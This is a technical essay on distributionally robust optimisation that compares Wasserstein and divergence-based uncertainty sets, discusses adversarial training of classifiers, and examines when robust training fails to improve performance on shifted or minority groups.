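*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies the worst-case share of misclassified inputs, which Ho-Nguyen and Wright had expressed through each input's distance to the nearest misclassified point. The adversary moves the closest inputs first, and the radius limits the average distance moved. With four equally weighted inputs at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2 and a radius of 0.15, it can move the first two and 60% of the third's weight to misclassified points, so the worst-case error is 65%.

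### When the inner search is hard

The search over z′ is easy at any λ if the loss is the largest of a few concave pieces and the cost is convex in z′, because each piece then gives a concave maximisation. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used this to turn the whole problem into one finite convex programme, with one group of constraints for each pair of data point and piece. With a thousand demand records and the newsvendor's two pieces, there are 2,000 groups.

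Neural networks have no such structure. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, whose output has kinks, and they recommend smooth units instead. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that smoothness doesn't help much in practice. Known bounds on the slope of the image network AlexNet are around a million, and bounds on how fast the slope changes are generally no better. A λ above such a bound keeps the altered records so close to the originals that training is nearly the same as average-loss training.

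At a smaller λ, gradient ascent can miss the best move, as it does for the loss that starts at 20. With squared distance and λ = 0.02, the best move from the outcome 10 is to 35, where the loss is 15 and the penalty is 12.5, for a net gain of 2.5. But the loss is flat around 10, so gradient ascent starting there doesn't move.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found a second defect. In the best set of moves, no reshuffling of the destinations among the starting points would lower the total squared distance, but separate ascents can break this rule. In one of their examples with λ = 3, two points climb to two different peaks, and swapping the peaks would cut the average squared distance from 18.3 to 14.0. The swap would leave the unpenalised loss unchanged and raise the adversary's penalised loss by about 13.

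One remedy is to share destinations within a batch, so that each record jumps to whichever of the others' current positions is best for it and then resumes its ascent. If the data had also contained an outcome of 30, the outcome of 10 would have jumped there for a net gain of 2 and then climbed to 35. The other remedy is to train a network to move the records and force its output to be the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension that means an increasing function, so points can't cross, and in higher dimensions it rules out wasteful transport plans in general.

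They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the percentage of test images each model classified correctly, first unaltered, then under a suite of strong attacks, then with noise, blur and similar corruptions:

| Training method | Unaltered | Attacked | Corrupted | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 93.1 | 0.2 | 81.9 | |
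| Capped moves | 90.1 | 50.3 | 79.9 | 659 |
| Penalty, separate ascents | 90.1 | 48.9 | 79.2 | 1,320 |
| Penalty, shared destinations | 91.4 | 54.5 | 83.2 | 3,612 |
| Penalty, unconstrained network | 89.5 | 44.3 | 77.3 | 11,051 |
| Penalty, gradient of a convex network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 4,037 |

With separate ascents, the penalty did slightly worse than capped moves and took twice as long. The gains came from solving the inner problem better, which took five to six times as much computation as capped moves.

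### A continuous worst-case distribution

When P is a data set, the worst Q found this way consists of moved data points. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) objects that such a Q tells us nothing about points outside the training data, and a new record needs a new ascent. Zhu and colleagues therefore work with a continuous P. A theorem of Brenier's says that, with squared distance, the cheapest plan from a continuous distribution sends each point to a single destination. The adversary can then search over maps T, where T(z) is the destination of z:

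max over T of E_P[ℓ(T(z)) − (λ/2)|T(z) − z|²]

They represent T by a neural network and alternate between improving T and improving the model. Once T is trained, generating a new worst-case sample takes one pass through the network. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) treats this as a way to produce adverse but plausible scenarios, which could be useful for stress tests even when there is no decision to optimise.

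Training T all at once can be unstable, so Zhu and colleagues use a scheme from Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto. Each step maximises the penalised loss minus a second penalty, 1/(2γ) times the squared distance from the previous Q. For A, λ = 4 here is equivalent to the earlier λ = 2 because of the factor of one half, so the correct shift is again 0.25. With γ = 0.25, the shift goes from 0 to 0.125, 0.188 and 0.219, and the error halves at each step.

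For the inner loop to converge at an exponential rate, they assume that λ exceeds the largest upward curvature of the loss and that γ is large (at least 9 in this example). This is the same condition on λ that Sinha and colleagues use, and it means the guarantee covers only a fairly weak adversary. Under this condition and with a smooth loss, a simpler version that takes one step on Q for each step on the model also converges. The same analysis covers a KL penalty if the density of P is sufficiently log-concave, for example if P is normal with small variance.

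On a two-dimensional test problem, the model's final gradient was about 0.1 with the extra penalty, compared with 0.5 to 1.6 without it. On CIFAR-10 features, the network alone was consistently weaker than moving each point directly. Used as a starting point for direct optimisation, it came within 0.7 percentage points of the direct methods under attack and reduced the number of optimisation steps. The unconstrained network in the table above was also the weakest of the robust methods, so I would use a learned map to start the search, or build it from a convex network, rather than rely on an unconstrained network as the adversary.

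## Deciding between a divergence and a Wasserstein penalty

The choice between a divergence and a Wasserstein penalty should start from the change one fears. Suppose a loss of 20 that nobody has recorded takes a probability of 0.05 from A's loss of 10. Or suppose the data come half from one group and half from another, and the mix then shifts to 90/10. The table measures both changes, with distance as the transport cost:

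| Change | KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen loss of 20 takes 0.05 from the loss of 10 | ∞ | 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The same, but the unseen loss is 2,000 | ∞ | 0.056 | 0.05 | 99.5 |
| Groups 1 unit apart shift from 50/50 to 90/10 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, but the groups are 100 units apart | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.4 | 40 |

### An outcome that is missing from the data

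Every distribution in a KL ball, whatever its radius, gives the unseen loss of 20 zero probability. This matters less if the data already contain a large loss. The new loss raises A's expected loss from 4 to 4.5, and a KL adversary can do the same by making the observed loss of 10 slightly more likely. Leaving out the unseen loss is a serious problem when the data contain no large losses to reweight.

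Some generators, such as reverse KL, let the adversary add unseen outcomes, but the penalty is the same whether the added outcome causes a loss of 20 or 2,000. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show the effect on a newsvendor who pays 1 for each unsold copy and 1 for each missed sale. They drew 50 or 500 observations of demand, which lay between 0 and 100, either from the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses or from a geometric distribution that usually gives low demand. They set the radii so that each ball contained the true distribution with probability above 95%.

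Under reverse KL, the worst distribution had a large spike at a demand of 100, especially with 50 observations. For the coin tosses, the true probability of that demand is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The spike is at 100 only because that was the chosen upper limit, and a limit of 1,000 would have moved it to 1,000. Under the Wasserstein distance, the worst distribution for the coin tosses was smooth, with one peak at low demand and another at high demand.

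The Wasserstein result looks far more sensible, but Gao and Kleywegt judged it from histograms and reported no costs. If the transport cost is distance, a ball of moderate radius would also leave the order unchanged, as it did for the newsvendor in the previous section. The only divergence they tested was reverse KL, and a KL adversary cannot create a spike at 100 unless the data include a demand of 100.

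Another easy way to repair KL is to add the missing outcome to the reference distribution. If the reference gives the loss of 20 a weight of 0.01 and scales the other weights down, the KL divergence in the first row of the table falls from infinity to 0.045. With a weight of 0.001, it is 0.15. This works when somebody can list the missing outcomes and guess roughly how likely they are. A Wasserstein ball doesn't need that list, but it needs a range of possible outcomes and a distance between them.

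### A change in the mix

A divergence is the better choice when the uncertainty is about the relative sizes of two groups. Suppose a plan loses 2 per customer in one group and 6 in the other. The groups are now equal in size, so the average loss is 4, and it would rise to 5.6 if the higher-loss group grew to 90% of customers. The worst case over a KL ball of radius 0.368 around the current mix is exactly 5.6, regardless of how much the groups differ in other ways.

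The radius of a Wasserstein ball must cover the distance needed to turn members of one group into members of the other. If the groups are 10 units apart, the radius must be 4, which also lets the adversary move every record by 4 units within its own group. If each unit of such movement can raise the loss by 1, the worst case is at least 8, because the ball contains many changes that nobody was worried about.

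The transport cost of changing an image's label is often set to infinity. The Wasserstein distance between a 50/50 and a 90/10 mix of two classes is then infinite too, so no ball of finite radius around one mix contains the other. KL balls likewise exclude any distribution that gives positive probability to losses that have zero probability under the reference distribution.

People can also worry about both kinds of change at once, in different parts of the data. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, considers a state government deciding who should join an employment programme, using a randomised trial from another state. The two populations may differ in age and past earnings, and people with the same age and past earnings may respond differently to the programme. Kido lets the mix of characteristics change only by reweighting, so the target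 state can't contain kinds of people who were absent from the trial, but lets the responses move anywhere within a Wasserstein ball. On data from welfare-to-work experiments of the early 1980s, the resulting rule gave higher average outcomes in the target population than a naive rule.

### What counts as a small change

An f-divergence does not change when the outcomes are relabelled, which is an advantage when they are product codes or diagnoses with no clear distance between them. A Wasserstein distance requires the modeller to specify those distances. If a record contains age in years and income in euros and the modeller doesn't rescale them, a one-year difference in age counts as much as a one-euro difference in income.

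When the outcomes have a natural distance, ignoring it can give absurd results. Gao and Kleywegt give the example of a photograph taken with a device that loses contrast, so that black pixels come out somewhat lighter and white ones somewhat darker. The KL divergence from the observed histogram of 256 grey levels is 5.05 for the true picture and only 2.33 for a picture too dark to make out. Any KL ball that contains the true histogram therefore also contains the dark picture's. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0, so the true picture is closer. The example favours the Wasserstein distance because the distortion shifts grey levels, but measurement errors are often of this kind.

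### Rare failures

The case for a Wasserstein ball is strongest when a disaster rarely appears in the data. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) studies networks whose parts occasionally fail. In a power grid, the operator sets the generators, some transmission lines may fail, and the operator then adjusts, with a high cost for any imbalance. Each outcome is a list with a zero or one for each line, so ten lines have 1,024 possible outcomes.

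The tests used three standard grids with 14, 30 and 118 nodes, and about one record in ten contained a failure. They covered several sample sizes between 10 and 1,000, with 100 training sets drawn at each size, and measured the cost of each decision on 1,000 new records. The Wasserstein method cut the cost by roughly 15%, 10% and 5% on the three grids compared with minimising the average cost on the training data, and by up to 7% in a separate network design problem. The gains were largest for small samples and shrank as the data grew. Classical robust optimisation, with the best limit on the number of simultaneous failures, also did worse than the Wasserstein method on the three grids, by about 5%, 1% and 15%.

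These gains are consistent with Lam and Wang's result that robustness rarely lowers the average loss when training and future data come from the same distribution. That result describes large samples, and the samples here were often too small to include any failures. With ten records, more than a third of the training sets contain no failure. Every record in such a set has the same loss, so a KL adversary can't raise the average loss by reweighting them.

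The study compares Wasserstein with only one divergence, total variation, on a small example with three nodes that can fail. Total variation did no better than the raw data at any radius, and sometimes did worse. Its adversary can add only the single worst outcome, in which everything fails, and preparing for that does not help much when one node fails. Total variation is itself a Wasserstein distance, with a transport cost of 1 for any change, whatever its size, so Wasserstein's advantage depends on a good transport cost. Subramanyam and colleagues use the number of parts that differ, which puts rarer outcomes further from the normal state.

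The comparison did not include a KL ball around a model that gives every line a small estimated chance of failing. That model assigns positive probability to all 1,024 outcomes, so distributions in the ball could put weight on any of them. The 15% is the gain over a method that ignores unseen failures, and the gain over a well-built divergence method might be smaller.

The gains grew with the cost of a failure, and ignoring failures did little harm when they were rare and cost little. The best radius differed between the grids, so a user would have to find it by cross-validation.

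### Where a divergence has the advantage

Computing the worst case under a divergence penalty requires only the losses at the recorded outcomes. These losses can come from a simulator, a neural network or accounting records. A Wasserstein penalty also requires evaluating the loss at outcomes that were not recorded and searching among them.

That search is often the bottleneck. Subramanyam and colleagues tried two demanding methods on the 118-node grid with 1,000 records, and neither finished within an hour, though one was an approximation. They relied on a faster approximation. The crudest approximation they tested, which lets a line fail partially, was off by as much as 50% at large radii. With a KL ball, the adversary's part of the same problem is a calculation on 1,000 stored losses.

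The Wasserstein method can also leave the decision unchanged. Kido finds that in special cases a rule that assumes responses do not change is already the robust rule. This can happen when outcomes have no lower limit. The adversary can then lower the average outcome of whichever treatment the rule picks by the full radius, so the ranking of the treatments stays the same. Divergence penalties depend on how spread out the losses are, so they distinguish a steady decision from a risky one.

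The case for a divergence is therefore strongest when the record is long and contains every kind of outcome, the doubt is about how often each will occur, and the loss is hard or impossible to evaluate at points outside the record. Few experiments test this case directly. The comparisons by Gao and Kleywegt and by Subramanyam and colleagues both involve outcomes missing from the data, which is where divergences are weakest.

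### How large the ball must be

With continuous outcomes, an f-divergence ball of useful size around the data can't contain the true distribution. It can still give valid bounds on the expected loss, as Lam's tests showed. The true distribution gives every recorded value probability zero, so the two distributions have no outcome in common, and every f-divergence takes its largest possible value, φ(0) plus the growth rate. This is infinite for KL and 1 for total variation. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* that a ball that large also allows all the probability to sit on the worst outcome. Adding 0.01 to each of A's four outcomes is enough to push every f-divergence to its maximum, although the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01.

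A Wasserstein ball can contain the true distribution, but in high dimensions it has to be large. With n records in d dimensions, the necessary radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many records. With a million records, n^(−1/d) is about 0.25, while 1/√n is 0.001.

Having finitely many outcomes doesn't remove the problem. Subramanyam and colleagues prove that the truth lies in the ball with probability at least 1 − β if the radius is at least

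D · √((K log(n + 1) + log(1/β))/(2n))

where K is the number of outcomes and D is the largest distance between two of them. One can derive this in three steps. Sanov's theorem limits the reverse KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the truth, Pinsker's inequality turns that into a limit on total variation, and moving a unit of probability costs at most D. For ten lines, K is 1,024 and D is 10. With 1,000 records and β = 0.05, the radius comes out at 18.8. That exceeds D, so the ball contains every distribution. About 4,300 records are needed before the formula excludes anything. In their experiments they kept the dependence on n and tuned the constant.

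As with divergence balls, though, the ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution for the bound to be valid. If the transport cost is squared distance and the points can move a typical distance ρ, the worst-case expected loss rises by about ρ times the typical slope of the loss. The sampling error this has to cover is about the standard deviation of the loss divided by √n, so a ρ proportional to 1/√n is enough in any number of dimensions. With 100 observations of A's outcomes, ρ = 0.69 gives a bound of 4.69, the same as the half chi-square ball gave earlier.

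*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves that, for finite samples, the worst case over the ball around the data is with high probability at least the true expected loss, for every model in the class at once. Earlier results for general models either needed the n^(−1/d) radius or came with error terms. The theorem requires that the outcomes lie in a bounded region, that the losses are smooth, and that no model's loss is nearly flat on average. The newsvendor's loss has a kink, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

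Their theorem also allows a radius that doesn't shrink, to guard against the distribution changing after the data are collected. If ρ is twice the minimum ρₙ that sampling error requires, the bound holds for every distribution whose squared distance from the truth is at most ρ²/2. But beyond a critical radius, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst outcome for some model, and the data no longer matter. For A, if no outcome can exceed 10, this happens once the average squared distance reaches 48.5.

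Even below that limit, a ball large enough to cover a big shift may make the decision too cautious. To address this, Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, intersect two Wasserstein balls when predicting an outcome for a new kind of customer. One ball surrounds an estimate from similar past customers, which is reliable where the data are dense. The other surrounds an estimate from a formula such as a linear regression, which extrapolates better but may have the wrong form. The adversary can choose only distributions that lie in both balls. If the estimates are too far apart for the radii, the intersection is empty.

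### Smoothing the Wasserstein search

Several hybrids keep the transport cost and borrow the log-mean-exp from KL. The Wasserstein dual requires the largest value of loss minus penalty over all destinations. Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, studies the replacement

β log E[exp((ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′))/β)]

where z′ comes from a sampling distribution that the user chooses, and β is a small number. As β falls to zero, this tends to the maximum. Nobody has to climb to the best destination, because random draws find its neighbourhood.

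Gradient ascent from the outcome 10 failed to find a gain of 2.5 in the previous section's example with the loss that starts at 20. With draws spread evenly between 0 and 60, the smoothed value is 1.55 at β = 0.5, 2.23 at β = 0.1 and 2.46 at β = 0.01. For squared distance and sufficiently smooth losses, Le proves that the error is at most a constant times β|log β|. Le also shows that the smoothed gradients approximate those of the original problem when β is small and there are enough draws, provided λ stays away from zero.

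A small β needs many draws, though. At β = 0.01, nearly all of the average comes from destinations within 1 unit of the best one, and about one draw in thirty lands there. In ten dimensions, such draws would be too rare to estimate the average unless the sampling distribution already favoured bad outcomes.

Adding the same kind of entropy term to the distance, as a KL penalty on the transport plan, gives the Sinkhorn discrepancy. Blanchet and colleagues show that a Sinkhorn ball is equivalent to a KL ball in which each record is first replaced by a cloud of nearby points and the adversary then reweights the points within each cloud. The adversary can therefore reach new outcomes, which plain KL doesn't allow. But each record keeps its total weight, so a change in the mix of groups is penalised as heavily as before. The smoothing also leaves every distribution some way from the data. With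 squared distance, an entropy weight of 1 and a reference spread evenly between 0 and 60, a Sinkhorn ball around A's outcomes is empty unless its radius is at least about 3.5.

Azizian and colleagues extend their guarantee to entropy-regularised problems, with some changes to the conditions. They warn that the choice of sampling distribution biases the robust value.

### Moving and reweighting together

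Blanchet and colleagues also let the adversary do both things to each record. A record starts with weight 1 at its observed position. The adversary chooses a new position v and a new weight w, subject to the weights averaging 1, and pays

θ₁ · w · (cost of the move) + θ₂ · φ(w)

The constants θ₁ and θ₂ are the relative prices of moving and reweighting. An infinite θ₁ forbids moves and leaves the f-divergence problem, and an infinite θ₂ forbids reweighting and leaves the Wasserstein problem. With the KL generator, the penalty form has the value

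λθ₂ log E_P[exp(ℓ̃/(λθ₂))]

where ℓ̃ is the loss after the best move, minus λθ₁ times the cost of that move. So one solves the Wasserstein search record by record, and then takes the log-mean-exp of the results.

With the four outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the loss that starts at 20, a KL penalty alone gives 0, since every recorded loss is zero. A squared-distance penalty with coefficient 0.02 gives 0.63, because the adversary moves the 10 to 35. Also allowing reweighting, with a KL coefficient of 5, raises this to 0.75 and increases the weight of the moved record from 0.25 to 0.35. If the loss is the largest of a few concave pieces and distance is measured by a norm, the combined problem becomes a convex programme that standard solvers can handle. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the combined approach on a linear classifier with 32 points. As the radius grew, more of the moved points were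 misclassified, and the points furthest on the wrong side received the most weight.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study a closely related construction. To get from P to Q, one first reweights P into some intermediate distribution R and then transports R to Q:

min over R of {D(R, P) + W(Q, R)}

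Choosing R = P leaves only the transport cost, and choosing R = Q leaves only the divergence, so the result is never more than the smaller of the two. With KL as the divergence and distance as the transport cost, the unseen loss of 20 is now at most 0.5 from the data, and the shift between groups is at most 0.368, however far apart the groups are. A single ball of radius 0.5 therefore covers both the unseen loss and the shift. Such a ball contains the whole KL ball and the whole Wasserstein ball of that radius, so its worst case is at least as bad as either of theirs. The two terms also have different units, so the modeller has to decide how much transport counts as one unit of KL.

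According to Birrell and Shen, earlier experiments with image classifiers found that this extra reweighting improved on several standard forms of adversarial training. The reweighting makes training concentrate on the most damaging altered images, so this is some of the better evidence that divergences add something transport lacks.

They prove a guarantee for a fixed radius. For pure transport, the probability that the best robust value on n records exceeds the one under the true distribution by more than 2Dₙ + ε is at most exp(−2nε²/β²), and the same bound holds for falling short by more than that margin. β is an upper bound on the loss, and Dₙ measures how flexible the class of models is. With losses between 0 and 1, a thousand records and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.7%. Under suitable conditions Dₙ shrinks as n grows, but it could dominate the margin for a large neural network. The theorem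 also covers transport costs that penalise only the distance moved beyond a threshold, which adversarial training often uses. The version with reweighting applies only to classification, and it has extra error terms that become large when some class is rare.

Smoothed f-divergences let one distribution shift by up to a fixed distance without penalty before the divergence is computed. With a distance of 0.5, the unseen loss of 20 has a divergence of zero, and a continuous true distribution can have a finite divergence from a data set. Birrell and Shen report that the existing guarantee for smoothed f-divergences is one-sided: the robust value from the data is probably an upper bound on the robust value under the true distribution. Their own guarantee shows that the two values converge, which matters more when the radius describes an attacker and stays the same however many records one collects.

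## When robust training of a predictor fails to help, and how to tell

People who train predictors usually want something more specific than a low worst-case loss, such as fewer mistakes on a hidden group of customers or on next year's records. Robust training can lower the worst-case loss without reducing those mistakes.

### Early evidence that it can help

Suppose 90% of the records scatter around 0 and 10% around 10, with no labels showing which group each came from. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is 1, far from the small group. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) proves that under the cap on ratios, the robust estimate tends to the point midway between the groups, here 5, as the cap loosens. The method doesn't need group labels because records far from the estimate have the largest losses.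 However, the robust estimate is worse for the 90% of records around 0.

Their paper, which came out as a journal article in 2021, also tests the half chi-square ball on real data. In one test they trained classifiers on 60,000 handwritten digits and swapped up to 10% of them for typewritten ones. The robust classifier used a radius of 50, enough to contain every group that makes up at least 1% of the data. These are the error rates on typewritten digits, in percent:

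| Typewritten share in training | All digits, average loss | All digits, robust | Digit 9, average loss | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4 | 16.8 | 30.1 | 26.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.1 | 10.4 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

On handwritten digits, the robust classifiers did at most 0.2 percentage points worse. But the gains were uneven. When the training data contained no typewritten digits, robust training raised the error on a typewritten 6 from 35.6% to 38.4%.

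Duchi and Namkoong also trained classifiers to recognise 120 dog breeds from 12,000 photographs, and counted an answer as right if the true breed was among the five best guesses. On each classifier's worst breed, accuracy was 3% with average-loss training and 17% with the robust method. Accuracy over all breeds also rose, from 28% to 38%, which makes the result hard to interpret, because protecting against a worst case should lower average accuracy. They suspect the ball worked partly as a regulariser. When they predicted violent crime rates for 2,118 communities, the robust method had a similar or slightly higher median error than ordinary regularised regression and a much smaller maximum error.

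All three tests used linear models on fixed features. Later studies with neural networks and naturally occurring shifts often found smaller gains or none, for four main reasons.

### When the loss is only right or wrong

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which gives each record a loss of 0 or 1. If the error rate is e, the variance of the loss is e(1 − e), so the worst case over a half chi-square ball is

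e + √(2r e(1 − e))

until it reaches 1. At r = 0.25, an error rate of 0.1 gives 0.31 and an error rate of 0.2 gives 0.48. The value rises with e, so the ball ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does. Hu and Hong's result on the probability of a bad event is the KL version, and Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove it for f-divergences in general.

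A classifier that is wrong on a tenth of every group scores 0.31. So does a classifier that is wrong on everyone in one group, which makes up a tenth of the data, and right on everyone else, even though it is useless to that group.

Training normally replaces the error rate with a smooth loss such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is positive when the answer is right, and its size grows with the model's confidence. This doesn't solve the problem, because a solution of robust training is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, as Hu and colleagues prove. With the KL penalty at λ = 1, robust training minimises the log-mean-exp of the loss ℓ, which is the same as minimising the average of exp(ℓ). For the logistic loss, exp(ℓ) is 1 + e^(−m). The constant 1 doesn't affect the solution, so robust logistic regression is ordinary training with the exponential loss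 e^(−m). A confident mistake with m = −5 has a logistic loss of about 5 and an exponential loss of about 148.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, both losses lead to the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution. In practice, the steeper loss mainly makes the model more sensitive to bad records. The sign of this is that the worst-case training loss improves while the error rates for the groups people care about do not. Regression avoids this problem when training and testing use the same loss, but it is just as sensitive to bad records.

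Hu and colleagues' remedy is to have the user sort the records into groups, by class or by the time or place of collection, and let the adversary change only the sizes of the groups. For half chi-square, the worst-case error is then the average error plus √(2r) times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups, as long as no weight turns negative. Suppose there are two equal groups and r = 0.25. A classifier with 10% errors in both groups has a worst-case error of 0.10. One with 2% and 16% has a lower average error, 0.09, but a higher worst-case error, 0.14. Without the groups, the second classifier would have the lower worst-case error, 0.29 compared with 0.31.

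In tests on eight data sets, using linear models, a KL ball and the classes as groups, the grouped method had the lowest worst-case error on seven. On the Adult census data set, its worst-case error was 19.1%, compared with 30.4% for both average-loss training and the ungrouped ball, but its ordinary error was 18.7% instead of 15.3%. The tests used the same kind of shift that the grouped method trains for, so the gain depends on the user guessing the right groups.

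### When the model fits every training record

An adversary that reweights records can raise the average loss only if some records have higher losses than others. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which leaves every loss, and therefore the worst case, close to zero. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed the consequences for an adversary that may put all its weight on the worst group.

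One of their data sets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. CelebA contains 162,770 celebrity faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair when only 1,387 of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rare group there is pairs where the second sentence follows from the first despite containing a word like "never". The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

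| Data set | Usual settings, average loss | Usual settings, robust | Strong weight penalty, average loss | Strong weight penalty, robust | Stopped early, average loss | Stopped early, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | | | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, average-loss training and robust training both fitted at least 99% of the training records in every group, and robust training helped much only on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the perfect fit, either by stopping early or by raising the penalty on the size of the network's weights at least a thousandfold. A model that can't fit every record makes errors on some of them, and robust training changes which ones. Compared with the best average-loss result on each dataset, worst-group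 accuracy rose by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by one to four points. The stronger weight penalty didn't help on MultiNLI.

A linear model shows why reweighting loses its influence. Suppose the model has two coefficients, both starting at zero, and is trained on one record with inputs 3 and 4 and target 25. Each gradient step moves the coefficients along the direction (3, 4), and the only point on that line that predicts 25 is (3, 4) itself. Giving the record more weight only makes training get there sooner. With more records, the line becomes a plane or a larger space, which still has exactly one point that fits every target, provided there are fewer records than coefficients and no record's inputs are a linear combination of the others'.

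*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method that reweights records and reaches zero squared error ends at the same solution as average-loss training. The result holds approximately for very wide networks. A weight penalty changes this only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit. If the training loss with the penalty is still below ε, the predictions of a very wide network differ from those of average-loss training by an amount of order √ε. In a small check with six images of digits, average-loss training, fixed reweighting and group training all ended with the same coefficients when the penalty was 0.1 but not when it was 10.

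The theorems assume that training runs until it converges and that networks are much wider than most real ones. Stopping early avoids the first assumption and was enough for robust training to help in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, but Zhai and colleagues point to benchmarks on real applications where it brought no significant gain.

The symptom of this failure is near-perfect training accuracy in every group but poor test accuracy in some. Besides stronger regularisation, Zhai and colleagues suggest more data, a better pretrained starting point, or a classification loss that enforces a wider margin on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the training loss of a group with n records, where C is a constant to tune. This gives more weight in training to small groups, because the model generalises worse on them. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points from training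 to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest.

### When the adversary favours wrong labels

A mislabelled record has a large loss under a good model, so the adversary gives it a large weight. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people will reoffend. On all 5,049 training records, the cap and the half chi-square ball did worse than average-loss training, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The team then trained an ordinary model and deleted the 200 records with the largest losses, and did this five times. On the remaining 4,049 records, the robust methods were accurate and stable.

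Deleting hard records would make almost any method look steadier, so the team's next experiment is better evidence. They flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Average-loss training got only slightly worse, but both robust methods got much worse and became unstable again.

Their remedy sorts the losses in each batch, drops the fraction ε with the largest losses, and applies the robust loss to the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, some of them toxic.

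| Data set | Average loss | Cap | Cap, trimmed | Half chi-square | Half chi-square, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped in every comparison, but several of the gains are within the margins of error, which are about 2 to 4 points on the two larger data sets. Its effect on stability is clearer: on CelebA, trimming reduced the standard deviation of the capped method's average accuracy during training from 11.5 points to 4.0, compared with 0.7 for average-loss training.

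The method cannot distinguish wrong labels from rare kinds of record. On CelebA the best ε was 0.5%, and the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the images, so trimming 1% could remove that whole group. Zhai and colleagues also chose among the trained models using group labels, which aren't available when the groups are unknown. They tried to choose without the labels but found no satisfactory way.

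*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the trimming algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean, because its filter is only a heuristic. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother form of ambiguity aversion and proves that the method converges if filtering removes the outliers' influence. When someone can check the labels, correcting them is safer than either method.

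### When the set contains the wrong shifts

Even with clean data and a model that can't fit everything, robust training may prepare the model for changes that never happen. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows this trade-off for Wasserstein balls in an upper bound on the excess loss after the shift. Suppose the loss changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and the new distribution is 1 unit from the old one. The shift then adds 2 to the bound for average-loss training. A ball of radius 0.6 reduces this to 0.8, because only 0.4 of the distance is uncovered, but it adds a penalty that grows with the radius. Increasing the radius beyond 1 only increases the penalty.

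A modeller who knows nothing about the coming shift can't find the right radius, and Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. They find that a ball works best when the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction. If the modeller knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, a related method called robust satisficing can do better. It sets an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training distribution.

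An f-divergence ball allows every reweighting of the records within its radius, including ones that no real cause could produce, so the radius is only part of the problem. In the dog experiment, accuracy on the weak breeds rose with the radius up to 10 and then fell, which Duchi and Namkoong attribute to excessive caution. The sign of this failure is that the model does worse on average and no better on any shifted data. A smaller radius or groups that match the expected change can help, but it is worth first finding out what kind of change is likely.

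### Tests on real shifts

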